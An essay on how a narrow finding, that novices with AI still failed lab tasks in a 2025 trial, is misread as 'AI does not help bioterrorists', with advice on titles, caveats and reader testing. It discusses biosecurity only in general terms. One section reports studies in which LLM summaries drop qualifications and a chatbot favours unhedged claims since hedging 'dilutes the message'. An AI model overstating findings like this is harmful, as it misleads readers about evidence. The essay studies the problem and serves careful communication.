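> Most warnings about AI and bioterrorism feature a person with a chatbot and no laboratory training. That person would still have to do months of difficult practical work. In a 2025 trial, beginners with AI finished the core tasks no more often than beginners without it. AI does not help bioterrorists, and the lone amateur gets far more attention than he deserves.

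The last sentence is the narrow claim. A reader could come away from this passage with the broad claim in several ways, most of which don't require a dishonest author or a careless reader.

### What readers infer from silence

People routinely communicate more than they literally say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Grice imagined a driver who has run out of petrol and a passer-by who tells him there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be useless if the passer-by knew the garage was shut, so the driver assumes that it is open, or at least may be, even though the passer-by hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning a conversational implicature.

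The driver relies on the passer-by to cooperate. Grice thought people in a conversation generally expect each other to give as much information as its purpose requires, to have evidence for what they say, and to be relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener tries to work out what the speaker must believe for it to make sense.

Suppose a reader opens the invented passage wanting to know whether to worry about AI and bioweapons. Adapted from Grice's general pattern, the reader's reasoning might go like this:

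1. The author has discussed only untrained lone wolves, and the news about them is reassuring.
2. The author seems to be trying to tell me what I need to know.
3. An author who thought AI was helping states or trained biologists would have mentioned it, because it matters so much to my question.
4. The author can see that I will think this, and has done nothing to stop me.
5. So the author believes there is no other serious danger.

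Few readers would spell this argument out, but Grice accepted that people can grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as such an argument could replace the intuition.

Step 3 is the weakest. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the first person needs, presumably because the second person doesn't know any more. A reader could likewise conclude that the author of the invented passage doesn't know what AI does for states. The reader's choice of explanation probably depends on how knowledgeable the author seems. If so, readers are more likely to draw the broader conclusion from a respected biosecurity specialist who writes only about lone wolves than from an unknown blogger who does the same.

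Grice also noted that an implicature can be false even when everything the speaker said is true. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, and the passage's author could have done this by writing that states are a separate problem. Readers of an essay usually can't ask the author to clarify, as the driver could have asked whether the garage was open.

### The question under discussion

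The implicature arises only because the reader has a particular question in mind. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) models conversation as a kind of game organised around "questions under discussion", in which a remark is relevant only if it addresses the current question. Two people talking face to face usually know what the question is, but an author and a reader may have different ones. Here, the author may be asking whether AI companies test for the wrong attacker, while the reader wants to know whether to worry. The passage's title, "The AI bioweapon scare is over", makes this mismatch worse because it answers the reader's question and not the author's.

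A sentence can mislead when people reuse it to answer a new question. At a COVID-19 press conference in April 2020, the Swiss health official Daniel Koch said grandparents could hug their grandchildren because children "are not infectious". Bowker, in *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication*, points out that this could mean either that children don't generally spread the virus or that they never do. The difference hardly matters for hugging, which is fine on either reading. But people went on to quote Koch in discussions about reopening schools, where the difference does matter. Schools can open if children never spread the virus, but if they only rarely spread it, hundreds of them in one building might still cause an outbreak.

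"AI does not help bioterrorists" has the same problem.

| Question | If the sentence means "AI gives most beginners little help" | If it means "AI gives no bioterrorist any help" |
|---|---|---|
| Should companies do less testing with beginners? | There is some reason to | There is a strong reason to |
| Should they test how much AI helps trained biologists? | Yes, because the sentence leaves this open | There is little point, at least as far as terrorism is concerned |
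| Should governments worry about AI and biological weapons? | The sentence doesn't settle it | Only about states |

An author thinking about the question in the top row may not notice the ambiguity, because both meanings give the same answer to it. For a reader thinking about the bottom row, the answer depends on which meaning the sentence has. Even the stronger meaning doesn't cover states, so a reader who also dismisses the risk from states is concluding more than the sentence could mean.

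### Dropping a qualification

With an implicature, the reader adds a conclusion that the author left unstated. Readers and authors can also drop a limit that someone stated. Logicians call this fallacy *secundum quid*, Latin for "in a certain respect." Macagno (2022) describes its basic form as presenting a statement with specific limits as valid in general.

This can happen gradually, as people shorten a finding each time they repeat it:

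- In the summer of 2025, beginners who used LLMs in an eight-week trial did not complete the core laboratory tasks detectably more often than beginners who used only the internet.
- Beginners with AI did no better in the laboratory.
- AI does not help beginners.
- AI does not help bioterrorists.

The edits broaden the claim, though each looks like ordinary tightening. The second line leaves out the date, the length of the trial and the word "detectably", which was the only sign that the trial might have missed a real effect. The third no longer limits the finding to laboratory work, which matters because LLMs helped beginners a great deal with written problems. The last replaces beginners with terrorists, some of whom are experts.

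The philosopher Douglas Walton, quoted in *Hasty Generalization and Secundum Quid*, distinguishes two errors that are often both called hasty generalisation. The first is reasoning badly from a statistical sample to a wider population. The second is overlooking the qualifications to a rule of thumb that normally holds but has exceptions. A reader could make the first error by treating 153 beginners from the Boston area as a sample of the world's bioterrorists, and the second by accepting "AI adds little for people trying to do laboratory work" as a rule of thumb and then applying it to a trained insider like Bruce Ivins without asking whether he is an exception.

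Walton and Gordon group ignoring qualifications (*secundum quid*) with other fallacies in which an arguer jumps to a conclusion that the premises don't justify. But leaving out a qualification isn't always a fallacy. The passage omits that the trial took place near Boston, which is harmless because there is no reason to think that beginners elsewhere would get much more or less from a chatbot. It matters far more that the participants were beginners. A critic who accuses an author of *secundum quid* therefore has to explain why the missing qualification would change the conclusion.

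Authors also draw overly broad conclusions from their own work. A 2024 review by Uwe Peters and two colleagues, *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, found generalised claims in more than 52% of medical articles, even though the researchers had reported limits on how far their results applied. The reviewers suggest that scientists may have an unintentional bias towards generalising. If researchers can overgeneralise without meaning to, a broad sentence in an essay about AI is weak evidence that its author meant to mislead.

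### General statements without quantifiers

Most of those medical claims were generics, which are general statements without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". People accept the generic "Lions have manes" even though female lions have none. "AI does not help bioterrorists" is also a generic. It leaves open how many bioterrorists, which AI systems, what kind of help and what period the author has in mind. Adding "most" before "bioterrorists" would fix only part of this, because the claim would still cover every AI system, present and future.

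People accept generic statements on little evidence but infer a lot from them. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes four earlier experiments by Cimpian and colleagues about imaginary creatures called lorches. Participants often judged "Lorches have purple feathers" to be true even when fewer than half of all lorches had them. Other participants, who read only that sentence and estimated how many lorches had purple feathers, said more than 90%.

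This gap between accepting a sentence and drawing conclusions from it makes generics especially suited to a motte-and-bailey, deliberate or not, because the same sentence can serve as both the motte and the bailey. A writer who claims that "AI does not help bioterrorists" can defend the sentence with evidence about beginners, and many people will agree that it is fair. Someone who reads only the sentence may take it to cover nearly all bioterrorists.

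The effect is weaker with realistic material. In *How scientists communicate*, DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman (2020) summarise their research on 1,149 psychology articles. According to Bowker, 89% of these articles had at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract. Generics made up 16% of the sentences in abstracts and 40% of those in highlights, which are even shorter, so the shortest parts of an article were the most likely to leave out limits.

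DeJesus and colleagues then ran three experiments with 1,578 people. Some read generic sentences such as "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment." Others read more limited versions, such as one that began "Some people with dysphoria were" and ended "under certain circumstances". Readers judged the generic findings to be more important and, in only some of the comparisons, more conclusive and more widely applicable. The differences were small, and were largest when the limited version limited its claim in several ways.

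Bowker offers another explanation for these results, that the limited versions made readers underestimate the findings. A sentence with three qualifications may make people think the researchers found only a coincidence. The experiments show that the wordings produce different impressions, but not which impression is more accurate.

Clelland and Haigh tested real news headlines about health on 101 adults recruited online.

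Each participant received £1 and read 18 headlines. A third were in the original generic form ("Plasma therapy helps critically ill Covid-19 patients"), a third were in the past tense ("helped"), and a third had the word "some" added. Participants then estimated what percentage of the people described would benefit.

| Version of the headline | Average estimate of who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Generic ("helps patients") | 54.2% |
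| Past tense ("helped patients") | 55.0% |
| With "some" ("helps some patients") | 50.0% |

Using the word "some" lowered the estimate by about four percentage points, and using the past tense made no detectable difference. Even the generic headlines produced estimates far below the 90% for lorches, perhaps because people know that medical treatments often fail but know nothing about lorches. Readers who know little about biological weapons may give estimates closer to those for lorches, but that is a guess. All 18 headlines reported benefits, and people may read a negative sentence like "AI does not help bioterrorists" differently.

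### Why the author may not notice

Experts and laypeople seem to read the same generic differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. They also collected 100 responses from two chatbots. The ratings used five-point scales for how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how much impact it would have on the respondent. The table gives the average change in ratings when the researchers replaced a generic with a more limited wording.

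| Wording | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged ("might" or "the study suggests") | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Unlike in Clelland and Haigh's experiment, the past tense did lead readers in this study to interpret conclusions more narrowly, likely in part because some of them were experts. When a conclusion changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists lowered their rating of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. An author with a scientific background may therefore think "did not help" is obviously narrower than "does not help", while a general reader barely notices the difference.

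Psychologists also rated the generics themselves as less widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower than laypeople did. Scientists may therefore write a generic, read it narrowly and wrongly assume that the public does the same. This inference is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because participants weren't asked to predict how other people would read a sentence.

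Experts from unrelated fields, such as the humanities, rated the generics about as broadly as laypeople did. Their group was smaller than the researchers had planned, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that knowing the subject matters more than being well educated, and that an author shouldn't count on a lawyer or a senior civil servant to infer limits the text leaves out.

### The title

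Readers see a paper's title before its evidence. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested headlines that weren't false but emphasised a secondary point of the article instead of its main one. In the first experiment, 51 students scored 46% on a quiz about the articles after misleading headlines and 58% otherwise, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

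StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), which quotes an account in The New Yorker, reports that a misleading headline on a factual article made it harder for readers to remember details that didn't match the headline. They still drew sound conclusions because they noticed the mismatch and corrected for it, but misleading headlines on opinion articles did impair readers' conclusions. An essay about whether people worry too much about lone wolves is much closer to an opinion article, so its readers might remember that the trial involved beginners and still conclude that the whole danger has passed.

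Later work on clickbait is consistent with this. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, whose second study had 1,674 participants, suggests that correcting an exaggerated headline in the body of the article is probably not enough. One explanation is that people use a headline to organise what they read next. Someone who has just read that the scare is over may take each fact about beginners as another reason not to worry.

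But a bold title doesn't always have this effect. *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?* reports a randomised trial in which 144 people read research abstracts, some with titles that stated the conclusion outright. Those titles had no significant effect on confidence in the findings, which was in fact slightly lower with them. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and the participants were attending lectures on how to evaluate medical evidence, so they were probably more alert than most readers. The titles also stated the conclusions of the research, whereas "The AI bioweapon scare is over" goes well beyond the text beneath it. The mismatch between title and text may do more harm than the confident tone. (Trials of caveats in press releases and news stories bear on how an author can repair this.)

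### AI summaries

Some people will read only a chatbot's summary of the essay. Peters and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee which found that LLMs summarising scientific texts replaced qualified claims with unqualified generalisations. A summary that did this to the invented passage would keep "AI does not help bioterrorists" and drop the restriction to beginners and to 2025.

The 2026 study gives some idea of why. Its two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did (by 0.25 and 0.53 points) and as much more credible (by 1.05 and 0.69 points). The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and one response gave the reason that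 hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the humans, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

The chatbots in this study rated and chose sentences rather than summarising articles, so the results are only indirect evidence about summaries. The results also differ between the two models, both from 2025. To see how a current model summarises a particular essay, an author can ask it for several summaries and check whether they keep the word "beginners".

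### Testing the invented passage

None of these experiments used an argument about AI risk. Their material came mostly from psychology, medicine and ordinary news, and many of the measured effects were small. They also tested something slightly different, because estimating how many patients a treatment helps is a matter of degree, while extending a conclusion from lone wolves to states adds a new category of actor. Readers of essays about AI also often have firm opinions already, and a worried reader may resist a conclusion that a sceptical one would accept.

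Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by randomly assigning people to read the passage as it stands, with a narrower title, with "AI does not help bioterrorists" removed, or not at all. Everyone would then say how much they think AI adds to the danger from beginners, trained biologists, organised groups and states. Some people already believe the broad claim, so the group that doesn't read the passage is essential for measuring the passage's own effect.

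Suppose 30% of the people who read nothing dismissed the danger from states, and 40% of those who read the passage did. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They could also ask which kinds of attacker the passage had discussed. Readers who correctly answered "only lone wolves" but still became less worried about states would have remembered the passage's limit without applying it.

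## Wording the title, opening, limits and conclusion

Once an author has settled on the narrow claim and has evidence for it, the remaining job is to write it so that a hurried reader keeps its limits. Six steps do most of this work, in roughly the order in which a reader meets them:

1. Put the actor and the period in the title.
2. State the narrow claim in the first paragraph.
3. Follow it with a statement of what is not claimed, in which the author names a nearby conclusion and says the argument does not support it.
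4. Give the author's view of the remaining threats, even if that is "I have not assessed them".
5. Name the recommended action.
6. Repeat the limit in the conclusion and in every summary.

Each step costs something, usually length or drama.

### The title

Hong and colleagues called their paper *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The title includes the date, the type of AI and the population, so even someone who reads nothing else is unlikely to think the paper tested experts or the models of 2026. It is also dull and doesn't give the result.

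Livelier or shorter titles tend to leave out limits on the claim. Active Site titled its plain-language summary of the trial "Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?", which mentions novices but not the date. "Frontier AI" meant models such as o3 in that trial, but it will mean something else to readers in 2027. The text below the title does give the date and calls the result a "snapshot". Righetti's title, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers every kind of bioterrorist, though his report is about lone wolves who cause epidemics.

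Research on Alzheimer's disease suggests that news headlines may be more likely to mention a study's limits when the paper's title does. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, collected 623 papers on studies of the disease in mice, which don't naturally get it. About a third of the titles left out the mice. When the title mentioned them, 46.2% of the resulting news headlines did too, compared with 10.4% when it didn't. Much of this gap came from a single website that copies papers' titles word for word. Without the copied headlines, the figures were 19.9% and 13.6%.

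So journalists who wrote their own headlines usually left out the mice whether or not the paper's title mentioned them, and the author's wording mattered most where somebody copied it. People often copy titles into citations, reading lists and social media posts, and many readers read only the title. Triunfol and Gouveia cite a study in which nobody clicked on 59% of the news links shared on Twitter.

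They also found that, among papers that got any news coverage, those with mice in the title averaged 3.0 stories, compared with 3.9 for those without. Papers with mice in the title also averaged fewer tweets, 9.7 compared with 18.8. The title may not have caused these differences, since more exciting findings might lead to both broader titles and more coverage. If it did, an honest title could reduce a paper's news stories by about a quarter and its tweets by about half. But some of the lost readers would have been attracted by a claim the author doesn't make.

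If the title has room for only one limit, it should be the type of actor studied. Readers can often guess the period from the publication date, but they have no similar way to guess that "bioterrorists" means beginners.

### The opening

The narrow claim belongs in the first paragraph, before any scene-setting about test tubes at the White House. This gives away the conclusion and makes the opening less dramatic, but people who stop early will still have read the right claim, and so may software that reads only the beginning. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields an LLM judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors tend to put their doubts. The test covered one LLM and one publisher's journals, but it is a reason to state the limits early.

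Examples can define a term faster than a formal definition. Righetti lists Bruce Ivins, Omar Mateen and Ted Kaczynski (the "Unabomber") as lone wolves, and excludes Aum Shinrikyo. Including Ivins shows readers that "lone wolf" doesn't mean "amateur".

The next part is a statement of what the paper does not claim. Near the start of his executive summary, Righetti calls lone-wolf epidemic terrorism "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and says that other threats, such as anthrax and misuse by states, require separate analysis. This works better than "further research is needed", which would be true of any paper, because he names the conclusions his readers are most likely to jump to.

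*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) compared general and specific caveats. Participants read short science stories and rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. A general caveat about the need for more research lowered the rating by about 14 points. Adding a sentence on why the research was needed lowered it by about 19.

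The statement should also have its own sentence. Bott and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that readers pay less attention to a caveat in a subordinate clause ("Although states may be a separate problem, ...") because the wording presents it as something they already know.

A disclaimer probably won't correct the impression left by a title that makes the broad claim. Bott and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who read an explanation and then a correction kept using the explanation. The caveats in their own experiments worked better, possibly because they corrected something readers might infer rather than something the text had stated. In a paper titled "AI-assisted bioweapons are no longer a worry", the sentence "I do not claim that AI-assisted bioweapons are no longer a worry" would be a retraction, and many readers would probably still believe the title.

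### The remaining threats

After saying what the argument does not show, the author should say what they think about it. There are three honest possibilities.

| The author's view of a remaining threat | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is serious | "I think AI's help to trained biologists is a bigger danger." | The author has to give a reason, and readers who came for reassurance may leave |
| It is small too | "I also think states gain little from AI, for the reasons in part three." | The author has taken on part of the broad claim and needs evidence for it |
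| No view | "I have not assessed state programmes." | The essay looks less complete, and the author can recommend less |

Someone who hasn't assessed state bioweapons programmes has no basis for recommending that a government close an office that also protects against them.

An author can name these threats without describing how anyone would carry them out. The reader needs to know who the attacker is, which kind of AI is involved and how worried the author is. "State programmes", "organised groups with trained staff", "scientists with legitimate access to a laboratory", "later models" and "biological design tools" are specific enough. The author does not need to mention a pathogen, a source of materials, a gap in safeguards or which route would be easiest.

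Such details often appear after the word "because". An author who writes "I worry more about trained people because" will be tempted to explain what a trained person could do. It is safer to mention only the kind of evidence, as in "because people with relevant degrees gained more from AI in written tests". This is vaguer, and some readers will find it less convincing.

Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and then authorised publication. A blogger who can't convene a board can still ask a biosecurity specialist to read a paragraph they are unsure about publishing.

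### The action and the ending

If a paper doesn't recommend anything, readers will supply their own recommendation, probably "stop worrying." A specific recommendation, such as moving some testing from novices to trained biologists, rules out that reading. But it also gives critics something definite to attack, and the author may have to look up evidence about budgets or testing to support it.

The conclusion should then repeat the limit, even though this weakens the last line. The abstract, the newsletter blurb and the post announcing the essay should repeat it too, because some people will read only one of them.

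AI summaries are outside the author's control. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: claims without a quantifier, claims in the present tense, and recommendations. In one set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude's summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

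Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the problem persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026) reports that several state-of-the-art agents often oversimplified or drew conclusions that the evidence they cited didn't really support.

The most common change that Peters and Chin-Yee saw was the loss of a quantifier, so a limit that depends on the word "most" is easily lost. A limit that names the actor is probably more likely to survive, because a summary that drops "most" from "most novices failed" still refers to novices.

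### Whether caveats survive

The best evidence on what happens to an author's wording comes from health news, because journalists often write their stories from press releases and researchers can compare the two. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) made this comparison for 462 press releases from 20 British universities. It found that 81% of news stories exaggerated cause and effect when the press release had claimed more than the scientific paper did, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate.

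The team then extended its work to press releases from scientific journals. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that 46% of news stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one, compared with 10% when it did not.

In both studies the researchers only observed what press officers had chosen to write. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested adding a statement about cause and effect, usually a caveat, to about half of the releases, chosen at random. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news stories from that half and 10% of those from the other half, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead grouped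 the stories by whether the final press release contained such a statement, the figures were 20% for releases with one and under 1% for releases without.

The second comparison looks much more impressive, but it isn't randomised, because press offices could reject the suggestions or add caveats of their own. About 40% of the press releases in one half ended up with a statement, compared with 17% in the other. That mixing is enough to explain the weak randomised result. If a statement in the press release really adds about 20 percentage points to the share of stories with one, the 23-point gap between the halves should produce a difference of 0.23 × 20, or 4.6 points, and the observed difference was 5. The randomised result is therefore about what a real effect would produce, although it can't rule out no effect.

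Even so, four in five news stories dropped the statement. But when the press release's headline matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. An author should therefore state the limit in the title and the main claim, not only in a separate caveat.

### Whether qualifications weaken a text

In these studies, careful wording mostly didn't reduce news coverage, which may reassure an editor who worries that it will bore people. Adams and colleagues found that 53% of press releases in the half with suggested statements got coverage, compared with 56% in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, press releases with caveats about cause and effect got coverage more often than those without (63% and 47%), though the caveats may not be the reason. Exaggeration didn't clearly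 increase coverage either. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others.

Bott and colleagues found no sign that caveats made a story less interesting or harder to understand. In one experiment, they used stories with either appealing or dull topics. The topic changed the interest rating by 10 points out of 100, while the caveat changed it by 0.2. They also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom which press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no detectable difference to the students' choices, and only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave about press releases with caveats related to the caveats.

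These were science stories, and an opinion essay depends more on the author sounding sure. The objection has some force here, because caveats did make researchers seem less confident. Even a nonsensical caveat, introduced by words such as "One limitation of the research was", lowered the confidence rating by 6 points. Some readers evidently notice a caveat without taking in what it limits, and they may then doubt the narrow claim as well.

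An author who is sure of a narrow claim can state it flatly and use qualifications to mark its limits. "AI may perhaps be of somewhat limited use to some attackers" is weak and doesn't exclude anybody. "With mid-2025 AI models, most novices still failed the core laboratory tasks. I have not assessed state programmes" is firmer and has a much clearer scope.

### A post before and after

The following invented post has a typical broad title and argues mainly from the Active Site trial.

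> **AI-assisted bioweapons are no longer a worry**
>
> For three years, experts have warned that a chatbot could teach anyone to make a plague. Now we have the evidence, and AI does not help bioterrorists. In a 2025 trial, beginners with AI did no better in the laboratory than beginners without it.
>
> [...]
>
> The great bioweapon panic was a distraction. AI companies and governments should stop chasing it and move on.

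Suppose that the author, when asked, turns out to hold only the narrow claim. The post could then read:

> **AI companies' biological testing in 2026 focuses too much on lone novices**
>
> AI companies focus too much of their biological testing on people acting alone with little or no laboratory experience. In a trial of mid-2025 models, more than nine in ten novices failed the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI.
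>
> I think AI's help to trained biologists and organised groups is a serious concern, and I have not assessed what it does for state programmes or what future models will do. Companies should keep their safeguards and move some of their testing from novices to trained biologists.
>
> [...]
>
> AI companies should give trained biologists a larger share of their biological testing than they do in 2026, and lone novices less. This does not show that groups, states or future models are safe. A new trial with current models could change my mind about novices.

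| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| A title about all AI-assisted bioweapons | A title about lone novices and testing in 2026 | The old title was the broad claim |
| Three years of warnings come first | The narrow claim comes first | Readers who stop after one sentence have the right claim |
| "AI does not help bioterrorists" | Deleted | It covered experts and groups, whom the trial didn't test |
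| Beginners with AI "did no better" | More than nine in ten failed, with or without AI | The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference |
| Nothing about other attackers | A paragraph on groups, trained biologists, states and future models | Readers no longer have to guess what the author thinks of them |
| "Stop chasing it and move on" | Keep the safeguards and move some of the testing | The old advice would also have removed protection against attackers the post never discussed |
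| An ending about a "panic" | An ending with the limit and a result that would change the author's mind | People often skip to the last paragraph |

The new opening is more than twice as long as the old one, and fewer people will share the new title. The author also now has to justify both "too much" and "serious concern" in the middle of the post. If the author can't show that novices are given too much weight, the title has to be weakened again, perhaps to "AI companies should test more trained biologists in 2026".

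### Testing the draft on readers

Authors are poor judges of whether their own limits are clear, because they already know them. A better check is to give the draft to a few people who have not seen it or discussed it with the author, take it away again, and ask what the author thinks about state programmes, organised groups and future models. For the revised post, the answers should be:

| Question | Correct answer | Misreadings to look for |
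|---|---|---|
| What does the author think about AI and state weapons programmes? | The author hasn't assessed them | "They aren't a problem", or "They are the real danger" |
| What about organised groups? | AI's help to them is a serious concern | "They would fail like the novices" |
| What about future models? | The author hasn't assessed them | "They won't help either" |

The questions should be open, because one like "Does the author think states are harmless?" shows testers what is being checked. Testers should come from the intended audience. They should know that they are being asked about the author's opinion, not their own, and that "the author doesn't say" is an acceptable answer. Showing one or two people the title alone can also help.

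A small number of testers can catch a common misreading. If 20% of readers would misread the draft, the chance that five testers all read it correctly is 0.8^5, or 33%. At least one of five testers will therefore misread it 67% of the time, and at least one of ten will do so 89% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Share of readers who would misread the draft | Chance that five testers catch it | Chance that ten testers catch it |
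|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

This assumes that the testers resemble the eventual readers and don't confer. The author's friends are likely to read more carefully and charitably than strangers, so the real chances are probably lower.

If five testers all read a draft correctly, the author has some grounds for thinking that most readers will understand it, but can't conclude that nearly all of them will. Even if 45% of readers would misread the draft, there is a 5% chance that all five testers would read it correctly. With ten testers, there is the same 5% chance if 26% of readers would misread it.

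When a tester misreads the draft, the author should ask which words gave that impression and change those first, since another disclaimer further down may do nothing. The next round needs new testers because the first group now knows the answers. Bott and colleagues note that nobody has established how long readers remember a caveat, so asking a couple of the testers the same three questions a day later may also help.

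## Judging a suspected motte-and-bailey and answering the charge

An author who has tested a draft on readers may still be accused of a motte-and-bailey. The accusation is easy to make but hard to prove, partly because people disagree about what the term means.

### What the charge means

After Shackel's term became popular, many people called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, and in 2014 he tried to correct this. A fallacy is an invalid argument, but Shackel had named a kind of doctrine, meaning a body of claims that people hold together, some much easier to defend than others. A body of claims isn't an argument, so it can't be a fallacy.

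A motte-and-bailey doctrine makes some fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is to offer the reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey, which Shackel wrote as "Motte, therefore Bailey". An example is "Most beginners with a chatbot fail in the laboratory, therefore AI-enabled biological threats are negligible." Another way to exploit the doctrine is to assert the bailey and retreat to the motte under criticism, which is what most people now mean by "motte-and-bailey".

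The distinction matters when several people are involved. Suppose a blogger asserts the broad claim and a biologist defends only the narrow one. One person's claim doesn't make the other's argument bad, so a charge of fallacy against the pair would fail. Shackel thought a critic could still object if both had declared that they held the same doctrine, because the blogger could then use the biologist's defence of the narrow claim to keep asserting the broad one. But a biologist who merely doubts that beginners can make a virus hasn't endorsed the blogger's doctrine.

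Shackel also thought that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey was "invariably fatal" to it. That is too strong, since how well a claim can be defended depends on who is defending it and what they know. Most serious positions have a well-supported core surrounded by conjecture, and people explore a subject by making conjectures. Someone who gives up a conjecture and keeps to the core has conceded a point, and may return to the conjecture later with better evidence. For example, an author could say in 2025 that AI helps no attacker, retreat in 2026 to saying that it doesn't help beginners, and return to the larger claim in 2027 with good new evidence about trained biologists, groups and states. The fault is going back and forth between the two claims without new support. Even when a critic proves that someone has done this, the broad claim could still be true, because people sometimes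 defend true claims badly.

### The opposite accusation

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), describes weak-manning as the mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, which replaces a weak position with a strong one to make it easier to defend. Weak-manning replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack. Unlike a straw man, which is a position nobody holds, the weak position belongs to a real but unusually foolish opponent.

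Suppose a sceptic argues that AI companies focus their testing too much on novices, and a critic replies by refuting the claim that AI has no bearing on biological weapons. The critic can fairly bring up that claim if the sceptic made it last month, but is weak-manning the sceptic if only a stranger on social media ever made it. The two exchanges look identical from the outside, and Alexander warns that people who know the terms "weak man" and "motte-and-bailey" tend to end up using them against each other.

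His remedy is to "Taboo your words, then replace the symbol with the substance", that is, to stop using the disputed word and say what you meant by it. Two people arguing over whether "AI biorisk is overblown" would have to drop the phrase. One might then say that companies should run fewer tests with beginners, and the other that a state programme could gain a lot from AI. They may find that they agree on both points.

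Alexander adds that if it is even slightly hard to tell who is using which trick, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is good advice for people talking to each other, but less useful to someone reading a published essay whose author isn't there to restate it.

### A test in four steps

A critic who suspects a motte-and-bailey in a published text can check it as follows.

1. Quote the widest and the narrowest statements about the danger, word for word and with their dates. Keep enough of the surrounding text for a reader to recognise a joke or a hypothetical.
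2. Find the recommendation and ask which of the two statements it needs.
3. Look for a challenge to the wide statement, and see what the author did next.
4. Check whether one person made all the statements or several people did.

The second step is often the most informative. Advice to close a government biosecurity office, for example, depends on something close to the broad claim, however the author limits that claim elsewhere.

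The answers usually point to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What the critic finds | What the critic can fairly do |
|---|---|---|
| Openly broad claim | The author asserts the wide statement, argues for it and stands by it | Test the evidence for it |
| Unclear scope | Wide and narrow statements appear together, and nothing shows which one the author holds | Ask which one the author means |
| Motte-and-bailey | The author asserts the wide statement, retreats when challenged and later reasserts it without new support | Quote all three statements with their dates |
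| Overreading by others | The author keeps to the narrow statement, but other people repeat it as the wide one | Correct those people |
| Straw man | The wide statement appears nowhere in the author's work | Drop the charge |

A single text rarely justifies the third verdict. The charge is that an author makes a strong claim, retreats to a weaker one when challenged, and later returns to the strong one. Most essays contain only the first step, because nobody has challenged the author yet. A critic with one essay can show that its conclusion goes beyond its evidence ("motte, therefore bailey"), which is already a serious criticism. Showing the other two steps requires later material, such as replies to comments, an interview or the author's next essay.

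A sweeping title over a narrow argument is weak evidence of a motte-and-bailey, but checking how the author responded to challenges can tell critics much more. In an invented example, ten of 200 sceptical essays are by authors who habitually retreat to a narrow claim when challenged and later return to the broad one. All ten essays have mismatched titles, but so do 30% of the other 190, because editors write many titles and researchers often overgeneralise without meaning to. Only ten of the 67 mismatched essays, or 15%, therefore come from habitual retreaters. Critics then look up how all 67 authors responded to challenges, and find an apparent retreat and return for eight of the ten and three of the other 57. If they accuse only those eleven, they will be right about eight, or 73%.

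### Hersman and Nelson, and Mauroni's use of them

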